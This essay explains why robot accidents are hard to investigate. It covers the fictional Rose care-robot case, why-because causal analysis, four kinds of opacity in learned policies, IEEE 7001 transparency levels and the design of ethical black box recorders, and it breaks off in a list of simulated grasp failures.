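# Why robot failures are hard to investigate: opacity, missing testimony and the limits of explanation

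## How a robot failure is investigated

Robot accident investigation means finding out what went wrong when a robot hurt someone or failed at its task, and how to keep it from happening again. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional case. An elderly woman, Rose, has a robot at home that fetches her drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. One afternoon a neighbour finds her on the floor. When the paramedics arrive, the robot is moving about the flat with no apparent purpose, and it has not raised an alarm. Rose recovers. Winfield and colleagues think this could happen today, and that a real family in this position would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong.

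A robot fails when it does not do what its makers or users meant it to do, whether or not anyone is harmed. An accident is a failure, or some other event involving a robot, that causes harm; a near miss is one that could have caused harm but didn't. Robot accidents go back to the first assembly-line robots of the 1960s, and Robert Williams, who died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979, was probably the first person killed by a robot. Good statistics are hard to find. Winfield and colleagues cite a US government count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, and a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents in which only about a fifth happened while the machinery was running undisturbed. They expect robots in homes, streets and hospitals to have more accidents per machine than caged factory robots, because the users have no training and the surroundings keep changing. In 2020 there were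 hardly any figures to check this forecast against.

### The robot's loop and its policy

In simplified terms, every robot repeats the same loop. Its sensors take readings of its surroundings and its own body. Its software uses those readings to choose an action and sends commands to the actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement or sound. The sensors then take new readings, which include any changes the last action caused. Real robots are more complicated (Pepper, a humanoid that Winfield and colleagues use as an example, has 25 sensors and 20 motors), but the loop gives investigators a first way to divide up the problem. If a care robot does nothing for a woman on the floor, its sensors may have supplied bad readings, its software may have chosen a bad action from good readings, or the robot may have been unable to carry out the right command.

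A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns observations into actions. Engineers write a rule-based policy by hand, with rules such as "if a sensor registers a person on the floor and nothing moves for two minutes, place a call." Even if the rule is bad, an investigator can find it, read it and see which condition did not hold. To make a learned policy, engineers give a neural network many examples, often recordings of people performing the task, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs resemble what the people did. The result is a very large set of numbers, with no line about floors or phone calls that an investigator could read. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a general shift in the most advanced robot control from controllers that engineers derive analytically to learned models that cover the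 whole process from observation to action.

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are large learned policies that take camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robot movements. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) divides the typical design into an image encoder, a backbone that processes images and text together, and an "action head" that converts the result into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is the observation at time t (the images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own body) and Aₜ is a chunk of several future actions. One observation can therefore determine several movements. A policy can do this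 without a separate planner, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. An investigator then has no stored plan to inspect afterwards. Google DeepMind says its VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, can control robots ranging from tabletop arms to full-body humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

### Three questions and no blame

A safety investigation examines one event to prevent another. Investigators in aviation, rail and healthcare ask three questions: what happened; why it happened, and what weakness in the design or running of the system it reveals; and what should change. Winfield and colleagues apply these questions to robots, and *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) uses them again to investigate an accident that volunteers had acted out.

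Investigators use physical traces, such as a chair by a cupboard or a clouded lens, along with recorded data and testimony. Aircraft carry flight data recorders that log thousands of parameters. The proposed equivalent for robots is the ethical black box, which would store sensor readings, commands and high-level decisions. Investigators also read maintenance procedures and company policies, and interview people who were far from the accident but helped create the conditions for it. Marina Jirotka, who worked on the Rose case, insists in bidt's *Responsible Robotics* that a recorder alone does not improve safety and must support a wider process that includes witnesses and experts.

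Investigators keep this kind of inquiry separate from any inquiry into blame because the people who know most about an accident are often the ones who stand to lose a job or a lawsuit over it. Airlines and hospitals usually don't share what their safety teams collect with line managers or disciplinary panels, so that staff will talk. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Annex 13* (2024), which sets international rules for accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation.

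Britain has written the same principle into law for self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, government inspectors may investigate what caused an incident, including a near miss, but may not determine blame or liability. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* sets out the government's plans for a data-sharing firewall, under which the regulator that issues penalties will have no right to request evidence from the inspectors and will have to collect its own.

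The separation is incomplete, because an inspector's report may include findings from which a reader could infer blame, as long as the inspector offers no opinion on it. This seems hard to avoid, since a finding that a cleaning product ruined a sensor points fairly directly at whoever ordered the cleaning. Inspectors can require people to hand over information, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. The scheme should be fully implemented in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It covers only authorised automated vehicles, so a care robot in a retirement flat falls outside it. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no body for such robots comparable to Britain's air accident investigators.

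### Why-because analysis

Winfield and colleagues use why-because analysis, a method from Peter Ladkin and the RVS research group at Bielefeld University, to get from evidence to causes. The investigators gather whatever evidence they can and break it into single facts, each with a number and a source. They then remove any presumptions, following the RVS flowchart. The list must also include things that should have happened but did not, which Winfield and colleagues call "unevents". For a care robot, these can matter more than anything the robot did.

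The investigators pick out the accident itself from the list, meaning the event that most directly caused the harm, and place it at the top of a diagram. They put its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those, down to whatever level of detail they need. In the finished diagram, called a why-because graph, boxes represent events and states, and arrows represent causal links. No chain of arrows may lead back to its own start.

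Every arrow linking a cause A to an effect B has to pass the counterfactual test. A is a necessary causal factor of B only if B could not have occurred without A, with everything else staying the same. The philosopher David Lewis proposed this test in 1973 and, as RVS note, credited David Hume. The test identifies causes that do not belong in the graph. To find missing causes, Sanders, in *Why-Because Analysis*, adds a test of sufficiency. If all the listed causes could be present without the effect following, the list is incomplete.

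RVS's *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* applies the method to a real air accident. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. For nine seconds after touchdown the pilots could not get any of the brakes to work, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank. The first officer and a passenger died. The first officer would almost certainly not have struck the cockpit interior hard enough to kill him if the aircraft had not hit the bank, so the analysis counts hitting the bank as a cause of his death.

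Other arrows are harder to test. Carbon monoxide killed the passenger, but a version of events in which he breathed none would have little or no fire, a gentler impact and perhaps no accident at all. With so much changed, "everything else the same" means little, and the analysis relies on the pathologist's finding instead. The damage to the aircraft raises a different difficulty, because impact and fire both damaged it and either alone was enough. Without the fire the aircraft is still damaged, so the test gives the absurd result that the fire did not contribute. This is called overdetermination. RVS advise the analyst to identify such cases beforehand, expect the test to fail and settle the causal question some other way.

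### Rose's two accidents

The team in the fictional case begins by photographing the rooms of the flat and interviewing Rose, her neighbour, the paramedics, the manager of the retirement complex and a cleaner called Michelle, who was the last person to see Rose before the fall. Nobody but Rose saw the fall. She remembers climbing on a chair to reach an upper cupboard and slipping, but nothing after that. The neighbour was too shocked to notice the robot. Michelle noticed nothing unusual about it, but she tells the team that she ends her weekly routine by cleaning the door handles and the whole robot with disinfectant wipes.

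The team then reads the robot's ethical black box, which holds a time-stamped log of the previous 24 hours. The robot had been losing its connection to the home hub, which links it to the sensors around the flat, and one of these losses coincided with the fall. Its camera and other navigation sensors had apparently been producing erroneous data. The log has no entry for a fall, but it has several for the robot's spoken requests for help with the lost connection, which Rose most likely did not understand.

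The investigation needed both the log and the interviews. The log contains bad sensor data but doesn't mention disinfectant. Michelle knew about the disinfectant, though she had seen nothing wrong with the robot. Winfield and colleagues describe no bench test of the sensors. They write that the cleaning had "almost certainly" impaired them, which is about as strong a conclusion as the coincidence between the cleaning and the bad data can support.

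The team puts two accidents at the top of the graph, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Separating them helps answer what the family would probably want to know first, which is whether the robot caused the fall. It did not, because Rose would still have climbed on the chair and slipped if the robot had not been in the flat and everything else had been the same.

The silence afterwards is harder to untangle. The robot could have picked up the emergency in four ways, and all four failed:

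- Rose could have called out. She was too weak for her voice to reach the robot from more than two metres, and the robot was further away than that, most likely because without the hub it had no data on where she was.
- The robot's own sensors could have registered the fall, but the disinfectant had damaged them.
- The sensors around the flat could have registered it, but their data had to pass through the hub.
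- Her fall-alert bracelet could have sent a signal, but she had forgotten to put it on.

If Rose had been wearing the bracelet, the robot would still have failed to raise the alarm, because the bracelet also communicates with the robot through the hub. The same is true of the damaged sensors and the distance, because even if the robot had detected the fall, it could not have passed on the alarm with the connection down. On a strict reading of the counterfactual test, none of these is a necessary cause of the robot's failure to raise the alarm.

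That seems to leave the lost connection, and Winfield and colleagues do single out the system's over-reliance on the hub. But the lost connection does not cleanly pass the test either. If only the connection were restored, Rose would still have no bracelet on, and the robot's own sensors, which its fall detection also used, would still be damaged. The robot might still not have found her, and that possibility is enough to fail the test. The burning aircraft raised much the same problem. The solution is to give each route to an alarm its own branch of the graph, as Winfield and colleagues do, and to ask what blocked that route.

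This is also more useful to know for prevention. The team recommends, in order of priority, a backup link for the robot over the mobile phone network, connection warnings that go to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose, a hub that can place an emergency call by landline, more sensitive microphones, a daily reminder about the bracelet, and no more disinfectant on the robot. The bracelet reminder ranks low because wearing the bracelet would have made no difference that day, and a reminder is only useful once the signal has another way out of the flat.

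The investigation goes this well because of how Winfield and colleagues set up the case. The robot kept a usable record, and its faults, a dropped wireless link and some damaged sensors, were ordinary ones that engineers know how to look for. Investigators could also question a cleaner. The robot's policy hardly matters here, and Winfield and colleagues don't need to specify whether it was rule-based or learned, because the faults lay in the sensor data and the connection needed to send the alarm. Suppose instead that the sensors and connection had worked, and that a learned policy had received a clear image of a woman on the floor and steered the robot past her into the kitchen. There might be no log at all. A good log would hold the image and the steering commands, with nothing to show how one led to the other, and the team could not question the robot about it.

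## Four kinds of opacity in robots

A robot is opaque when an investigator cannot find out, or cannot understand, how it arrived at an action. People tend to say that a robot lacks transparency both when it keeps no log and when nobody can follow how its policy got from an image to a movement, but a better recorder would help only with the missing log. Opacity has at least four sources, and fixing one usually does little for the others.

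### Unrecorded, withheld, unreadable, unrepeatable

Some data are never recorded. The robot's software uses a camera image and overwrites it a fraction of a second later, so nobody can recover it after an accident. Preventing this loss requires installing a recorder beforehand and deciding what it stores. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), Alan Winfield thought it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without a recorder.

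Other data are withheld. The manufacturer has the log on its servers but would rather not hand it over. Investigators need a legal or contractual right to the data, because better engineering won't make the manufacturer share it. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators of driverless-car accidents often got recorder data because someone chose to share it. The recorders were simple, and investigators could learn from them what had gone wrong but not why.

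A policy can also be unreadable. An investigator can have the recordings and the network itself and still be unable to tell why a particular image led to a left turn. A court order or more data storage wouldn't help. The investigator would need a reliable method for interpreting the network's internals, or a policy that engineers had built from parts people can follow.

Finally, a failure can be unrepeatable. An investigator who can't read a policy may still learn a lot by running it again if it does the same thing. But it may behave differently because the light in the room has changed, the manufacturer updated the software overnight, or the failure depended on a message that arrived a twentieth of a second late. To make a failure repeatable, someone has to save the exact software version and the inputs with their timing, and have a simulator or test bench to run them on.

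Exact replay is difficult even for software with no body. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for tracing responsibility when several AI models and robots act together and something goes wrong. For an exact replay, they need fixed model weights, fixed versions of every tool and a simulated environment that starts from the same random seed. They also run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because a busy server that processes several requests together may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. If the model runs on another company's servers and nobody can control these conditions, Du and Chen use statistics instead. They repeat the replay many times, estimate how much less often the accident occurs without the suspected cause, and report how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

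Robots add a further difficulty because their actions determine what their sensors take in next. If the policy turns the robot two degrees further in the replay than it did in the flat, the next camera image was never recorded, and only a simulator can supply it. The accuracy of the replay then depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

### Burrell's three forms

The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew the best-known distinctions between kinds of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), which deals with machine-learning algorithms such as spam filters. She distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy by companies or states, by technical illiteracy (most people can't read code), and by the way machine learning works at a useful scale. In the third kind, the algorithm combines so many variables at once that its workings don't match the way people reason, and expertise in programming isn't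 enough to make them understandable.

What Burrell calls secrecy corresponds to withheld data, and her mismatch of scale corresponds to an unreadable policy. Her third kind of opacity, technical illiteracy, doesn't need a separate place in a list for investigators, because they can hire someone who reads code. It matters a good deal to a family like Rose's, who would have to take an expert's word for what the code does.

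Burrell's list doesn't cover unrecorded data or unrepeatable failures, probably because she was writing about systems such as spam filters. Somebody usually still has the email that a spam filter misjudged and can run it through the filter again. A robot responds to a few seconds of events in a particular room, which may not have been recorded and are hard to recreate.

### Two delivery carts

A simple robot can be harder to investigate than a learned one. Suppose a hospital uses two delivery carts, and each runs into a patient. One is rule-based and has no log, while the other has a learned policy and a complete log, with camera images, commands, wheel speeds and the software version.

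Engineers read the rule-based cart's program in an afternoon and find nothing wrong with its rule to stop whenever the scanner registers an object within a metre. The scanner may have missed the patient, the brakes may have failed, or somebody may have left the cart in a maintenance mode that disables the rule, and reading the program doesn't reveal which. If the scanner and brakes work perfectly the next morning, as they may if the trouble was a loose connector, the investigators might never find the cause. But the learned cart's log contains a command to stop, issued more than a second before the impact, followed by wheel speeds that don't drop. The braking system failed, and the investigators don't need to know how the network arrived at the command.

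The carts could instead have different faults. The rule-based cart's scanner sits forty centimetres above the floor, and the patient's leg was stretched out below that height. When investigators lay a dummy leg in the corridor, the cart hits it every time, so they can explain the collision without a log. The learned cart's log contains a sharp image of the patient, evidence of working brakes, and a command to carry on at full speed, so the investigators know exactly what happened. They can run the policy again on altered images, and might find that it stops for a patient in a white gown but not for one in a green gown. That would be useful, but they still couldn't tell from inspecting the network why the gown mattered, or what else might have the same effect.

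In these examples, how hard a failure is to investigate depends on where the fault lies and whether it is still there the next day. An investigator can't work out either one just from knowing that the policy is learned, but they do know they will get stuck on the policy if they find no fault elsewhere.

### IEEE 7001

The professional engineering body IEEE (2022) has a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, numbered 7001-2021 but published in March 2022. It grew from the proposition, which Winfield called radical in his Robohub article, that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He added that people need different things from transparency. For example, an elderly woman with a care robot does not need to understand it as well as the engineer who repairs it.

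*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the standard, which has five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) up to 5, and an assessor checks whether the robot has the feature that a level requires. For users, level 1 requires a manual and level 3 requires a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" For the public, level 1 requires the robot to identify itself as a machine. The published version keeps the five audiences and five levels, according to the IEEE Standards Association.

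For accident investigators, the draft levels for robots are as follows, and each of levels 3 to 5 includes the one before it:

- Level 0: nothing.
- Level 1: a device that captures the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back.
- Level 2: a log with dates and times of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs.
- Level 3: a log in an open or industry-standard format, which also contains the robot's high-level decisions.
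- Level 4: a log that also contains the reasons for those decisions.
- Level 5: tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log.

A manufacturer may claim compliance after reaching level 1 for just one audience, such as the public. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that a claim of compliance alone is misleading, and want manufacturers to list the level for each audience.

The first three levels mainly address unrecorded data. The open format at level 3 should also help investigators who have a log but not the manufacturer's software for reading it. But none of the listed levels requires anyone to hand over the log, or to keep the old software version so that investigators can run it again. Even with a robot at level 5, investigators could therefore face withheld data or a failure they can't repeat.

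Level 4 is difficult for learned policies. A rule-based robot can log which rule fired, and that rule is the reason for its action, but a vision-language-action model has no such rule to log. Its developers could train it to produce a sentence about its reasons, but the sentence might not be true. Winfield and colleagues concede that level 4 requires access to internal processes that a robot's software interface doesn't normally expose. One difficulty they list in drafting is deciding whether a neural network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour.

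In one worked example, a fictional company specifies a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and settles for level 3 because the robot has only a few behaviours and will not learn. That seems sensible for a vacuum cleaner. But by the same logic, logged reasons matter most for robots that learn or have many behaviours, whose designers will find such reasons hardest to provide.

### From "unreadable" to "uninvestigable"

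From here it is a short step to a gloomier argument, which usually goes something like this:

1. Nobody can read a learned policy.
2. What nobody can read, nobody can explain.
3. So nobody can investigate accidents with robots that have learned policies.

Premise 1 is roughly right at present. Researchers can identify some of the structure inside a network, but they can't read a large policy the way an engineer reads a page of rules.

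Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "explain" means. If it means following the computation from input to output in terms that a person understands, the premise is true more or less by definition. But accident investigators usually mean finding causes that pass the counterfactual test, which they can often do by changing one factor and seeing whether the outcome changes.

*Audita* contains some evidence that this works on systems whose inner workings nobody can read. Du and Chen had a team of language models solve mathematical word problems. One model planned, three solved, one combined the answers and one checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and then, without looking inside any network, tried to work out which models were responsible for wrong outcomes. They scored each method by its distance from the true shares of responsibility, so lower is better. A language model that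 read the whole log and named a culprit scored 0.589. Changing messages and re-running the process lowered the score to 0.408. When Du and Chen also checked whether each model had done its assigned job (for instance, whether a solver's answer matched its own working), the score fell to 0.159.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because Du and Chen define the true shares with the same theory of causation and duty that *Audita* applies. The experiments also involve no physical robots. The method can identify the message that made the difference, but it doesn't explain why a model wrote it. Still, investigators could explain a good deal about a failure if they knew which component went wrong and on what input.

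Another result bears on the difference between unreadable and unrepeatable systems. Du and Chen tried a reduced version of their method on 184 existing logs of failures that nobody could re-run. It identified the right agent in about 41 per cent of them, while language models that simply read the logs did so in 41 to 51 per cent. The networks were no more readable in the earlier experiment, but the failures could be replayed, and without replay the method lost its advantage.

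The argument's conclusion also doesn't follow from its two premises. It needs a third, that one cannot investigate an accident without explaining how the policy chose its action, and this is false of many accidents. The policy's choice is only one box in a why-because graph, and in Rose's case the investigators reached their recommendations without needing to know what kind of policy the robot had.

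### What the accident records contain

Rose's accident is fictional, of course, and a sceptic could say that Winfield's team chose convenient faults. Real accident records are better evidence. Du and Chen compiled 42 entries, mostly from US workplace-safety sources, as a basis for simulated accidents on which to test *Audita*. They sorted the entries by causal pattern:

| Causal pattern | Entries |
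|---|---|
| A single wrong command | 11 |
| An omitted safeguard, such as a missing lockout, a defeated guard or an absent supervisor | 11 |
| Unexpected startup during maintenance | 7 |
| A preempted command or a defeated protection | 6 |
| A mixture of failures that caused harm only in combination | 6 |
| An error passed down a chain of commands | 1 |

A lockout is a physical lock that keeps the power off while somebody works on a machine. When a worker skipped the lockout, or the robot started up during a repair, investigators ask fairly ordinary questions, such as whether the power was off, who was supposed to check, and why they didn't. Omitted safeguards and maintenance startups account for 18 of the 42 entries, defeated protections account for a few more, and investigators can understand all of these without interpreting a neural network.

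Investigators evidently managed to say something useful about robots that had no data recorder, since the accident narratives that Du and Chen use go back to 1984. They presumably examined the machines and talked to the people who worked alongside them. Winfield and colleagues, who note that many robots in 2021 had no proper data log, therefore overstate the case when they write that accidents would be impossible to investigate without event data recorders. Without a recorder, investigators could not explain accidents that left no trace on the machine and had no surviving witness.

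Du and Chen wanted realistic causal structures, so their counts are not accident rates. Their 42 entries mix individual accident reports with published classifications and a study of 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Unexpected startup during maintenance was the most common pattern in that study. The study's total is lower than the US government's count of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, even though it covers two more years. The two counts must therefore use different definitions of a robot-related death, and with totals this small, the definition matters a lot.

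Someone who believes the gloomier argument could reasonably reply that the main sources are workplace records, so they will mostly cover industrial machines, many of them fenced off and repeating programmed movements. Du and Chen do not count how many were caged or how many had learned policies, but the second number is likely to be small because the period starts in 1984. Robots with learned policies that work among the public may fail differently. A care robot in a flat has no fence for somebody to leave open, and no technician climbs into it while it is running. Without those accidents, a larger share of failures would presumably come from the robot's own choice of action. These would fall under "a single wrong command", and when a learned policy produces that command, being unable to read the policy makes the failure harder to investigate.

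Du and Chen seem to expect something similar. Only one of their 42 entries involves a chain of commands, but they feature such chains prominently in their simulated accidents because AI systems increasingly pass instructions to one another. They also simulate accidents with two causes, either of which would have been enough, although they found no such case in the records. Rose's case comes close, and other home robots with several ways to call for help could well produce accidents of this kind.

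The records may also be biased because investigators write down the causes they know how to find. If a learned policy acts badly next to an open gate, the report will correctly list the gate as a cause, since closing it would have prevented the injury. But a later count of causes will then include many open gates and may miss faults in the policies. Forty years of such reports cannot establish that these faults are rare, because hardly any of the investigators had a learned policy to examine or a way to examine it.

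The more pessimistic conclusion is therefore too broad. The argument for it holds only for accidents in which the sensors, brakes and connection worked, the people did what they should, and the policy still chose a bad action. Even then, an investigator with a good log can establish what happened and recommend a separate rule-based emergency stop. But unless they find out what in the image led to the action, they can't tell the hospital with any confidence that retraining the policy has removed the fault.

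## What recorded data can and cannot settle

A log can help explain why a robot acted as it did only if it contains the right data. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) argues that every robot should have a recorder that continuously stores sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. Winfield and Jirotka thought investigators would need this to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that it was essential for establishing who was responsible. They also doubted that the public would trust robots without it. The recorder is called "ethical" because Winfield and his co-authors think it would be unethical for people to deploy a robot without one.

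*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses robots with an "ethical governor", a part of the software that reasons about the ethics of the robot's actions. According to the paper, if a data recorder stored each step of that reasoning, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot had made an incorrect decision. This is plausible if the governor works through explicit rules, but a neural network has no such steps to log. The paper leaves open what data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) adds the question of where to store the data.

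### The draft standard

Data should flow only from the robot's controller to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. In *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021), Winfield describes programming a recorder for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. The recorder logs the two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a number for the robot's current decision, such as 1 for "stop" or 2 for "turn left". Winfield's team also built a recorder for a robot called MIRO before writing a standard, according to *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022).

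Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published the standard as draft 0.1 and asked for comments. A recorder that follows it contains:

- one "meta data" record, which identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details;
- one "data data" record, which gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest;
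- many "robot data" records, which hold what the robot sensed, did and decided.

The draft includes this example of a robot data record, for a simple wheeled robot at 16:40:20 on 20 April 2022:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Battery level | 255 |
| Left wheel angle | −175.54 |
| Right wheel angle | 102.09 |
| Infrared sensor 6 | 0.23 |
| Infrared sensor 7 | 0.15 |
| The other six infrared sensors | 0.05 each |
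| Decision | Code 20, "obstacle detected" |
| Wi-Fi | Connected, good signal |

According to a note beside the decision, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. An investigator can check this against the rest of the record, which shows higher readings from two sensors than from the others and wheels that have turned in different directions. If there was no obstacle, the investigator can look for a faulty sensor. If there was one, they can ask the programmer why code 20 makes the robot turn rather than stop.

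Much of this is optional, however. Apart from its header, a robot data record has only two compulsory fields, the time on the robot's own clock and a checksum. (The example omits the clock time, but the draft is only version 0.1.) A manufacturer could follow the draft without storing any images, motor commands or decisions. The checksum is a number computed from the record's contents, and it no longer matches if they change. It should catch accidental damage, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so anyone who deliberately edited a record could compute a new checksum to match.

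### Aircraft, cars and robots

Winfield and colleagues compare the ethical black box with the flight recorders that larger aircraft have had since 1958 and with the event data recorders in cars. They say the car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds of data. Current US rules for cars, set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), require even less.

| Recorder | Contents | Period and rate |
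|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | More than 1,000 parameters, including controls, autopilot settings and the state of components | The last 17 to 25 hours |
| US car, 2006 rule | Speed, braking, throttle and similar data | 5 seconds before a crash, 2 readings a second |
| US car, new rule | The same kinds of data | 20 seconds before a crash, 10 readings a second |
| Robot, 2022 draft | Movements, sensor readings, images, sound, commands and decisions, nearly all optional | Movements every 2 seconds and images every 10 by default, until the memory is full |

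Under the 2006 rule, an investigator gets about ten readings of a car's speed, covering the five seconds before a crash. NHTSA's research found that this period was often too short to include the critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions or when a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore extended it, but manufacturers asked for more time to comply. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) lets them start with a quarter of their new vehicles in September 2028 and gives most manufacturers until September 2031 to cover the rest.

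Part of the manufacturers' difficulty was supplying enough reserve power. A car keeps the most recent seconds of data in temporary memory and copies them to permanent memory after a crash. If the crash cuts the power, a capacitor has to power the copying, and a longer record takes longer to copy. Without enough reserve power, the recorder could lose the data from the most damaging crashes.

A car's recorder saves data only if the impact exceeds a threshold or a device such as an airbag deploys. A near miss leaves no record, and a light collision with a pedestrian may leave none either. The robot recorder in the draft standard runs continuously, so it would capture near misses too, though somebody would have to retrieve the data in time.

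### Gaps in the log

At the draft's default sampling rates, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels one metre between movement readings and five metres between images. It could bump into somebody's leg and back away without either record showing the contact. The draft allows faster sampling, but this fills the memory sooner.

When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest record. At the default rates, a robot that logs movements and images writes six records every ten seconds, so a recorder with room for only 400 records, the number stored in one of the draft's examples, would keep about eleven minutes. Real recorders could hold far more, but a robot that is still working after an accident keeps overwriting old data. If the robot in Rose's flat had kept eleven minutes of data instead of 24 hours, its log would have contained mostly aimless driving. A crash triggers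 a car's recorder to save its older records, but the draft includes no such trigger for robots.

Clocks can also be wrong. The draft has separate fields for the recorder's time and the robot's time in case the two differ. One of its sample logs contains a "Halt" command at 27.1 seconds past the minute and, further down, a "Run" command with the same time, between entries for 38 and 40 seconds. This is surely a copying slip. In a real log, though, an investigator would have to decide whether to believe the time stamp or the record's position, and so whether the user sent "Run" at the same time as "Halt" or about eleven seconds later. Witnesses and household devices add more clocks, which an investigator has to line up before saying that a lost connection coincided with a fall.

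Some gaps will be deliberate, because a robot recorder in a home is also a surveillance device. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, thought investigators would be seriously interested in anything the robot and its user had said to each other. They listed video, voice recordings and the user's position in the home among the likely contents of an ethical black box, but left open how much of this to log. The 2022 draft has fields for sound clips and camera images but no rules on privacy. If a care home forbids sound recording, investigators may never learn whether a resident called for help. Someone who objects to a microphone in her bedroom still has a good case, and she may reasonably accept the loss of evidence.

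Car owners face a milder version of this. One anonymous commenter on the US rule asked for limits on third parties' access to speed and braking data. An IEEE group warned that strangers could delete or copy data through a car's diagnostic port. It also recommended a separate standard for automated cars that would have the record show whether a human or the machine was driving.

### The exoskeleton exercise

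In February 2024, volunteers acted out two accidents at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory so that investigators could try to explain them. Winfield and colleagues used a real exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms that helps bend and straighten the elbows. The volunteers improvised their lines, and only the one who played the victim knew the whole story beforehand. Two investigators arrived afterwards, one of whom, Carl Macrae, had helped write the Rose case and so already knew the method.

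In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift containers onto high shelves in a warehouse. He argues with Mike, who scans the labels and supervises him. They scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike goes home, but Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor. A box falls on Paul's face, and a second supervisor finds him unconscious.

The witnesses disagreed. Mike claimed Paul had used the extra strength of the exoskeleton to push him on purpose. Paul denied pushing Mike and said Mike had been goading him and trying to unbalance him. Paul said of the box that he had tried to protect his face, but the exoskeleton had stopped him from moving his hands. His manager suspected that Paul was upset after the argument and had made a wrong movement. According to the script, the paramedic could not move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton was too stiff.

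The ethical black box logged twelve values once a second: readings from four muscle sensors, two signals that activate the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The muscle sensors detect electrical activity in the wearer's biceps and triceps, which the exoskeleton uses to determine when to assist. On the day, an unplanned fault prevented the recorder from capturing any data from these sensors.

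The log recorded no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle. The investigators took this as a sign that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but they had little confidence in it without the muscle data. Even complete data might not have settled the matter, because a shove can take less than a second and fall between two readings, and someone can shove with a shoulder while keeping both elbows still. Sensors on Paul's arms also could not have shown whether a push was deliberate.

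The falling box was easier to investigate because all the values in the log dropped to zero at the time of the accident. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, and they were right, since the organisers had planned to disconnect it. But a log full of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, as Winfield and colleagues point out in their discussion of the exercise, so they overstate the case when they call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working.

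The witnesses' accounts favour a fault in the exoskeleton itself, because a broken recorder would not stop Paul from moving his hands or make the exoskeleton stiff for the paramedic. The log counts against the manager's theory that Paul simply made a wrong movement, although Paul might also have been upset.

The log did not record why the power had failed. In a real warehouse, the cause might have been a drained battery, a loose connector or a cable that somebody had pulled out. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load if it lost power, which would help in all of these cases.

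The investigators interviewed everyone before they opened the log. Afterwards, they thought it would have been better to read the log first, because the data would have helped them ask more precise questions. They also saw a danger in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found the muscle and control data hard to interpret. They wanted software that could plot the values over time or play them back as an animation.

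### Records of what happened and evidence of why

An accurate record of what happened can still be useless for finding out why. A recording is evidence of a failure's cause only if it would differ depending on the cause. Suppose a camera records a robot's gripper dropping a cup. The cup may have slipped because the gripper was too weak, because the cup was greasy, or because somebody had filled it with sand. If the video would look the same in all three cases, more of it won't show which one happened.

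An investigator can seldom check this after a real accident, because nobody knows the true cause for certain. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, avoided the problem by producing the failures themselves. In a physics simulator, a robot arm had to pick up a named object from a table and carry it somewhere. The program that controlled the arm succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time when left alone. Pathak and Krishna then introduced one of ten faults, varied how severe it was, and kept the attempts that failed:

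- In grasp failures, the object slipped out of the gripper because the grip was too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery.
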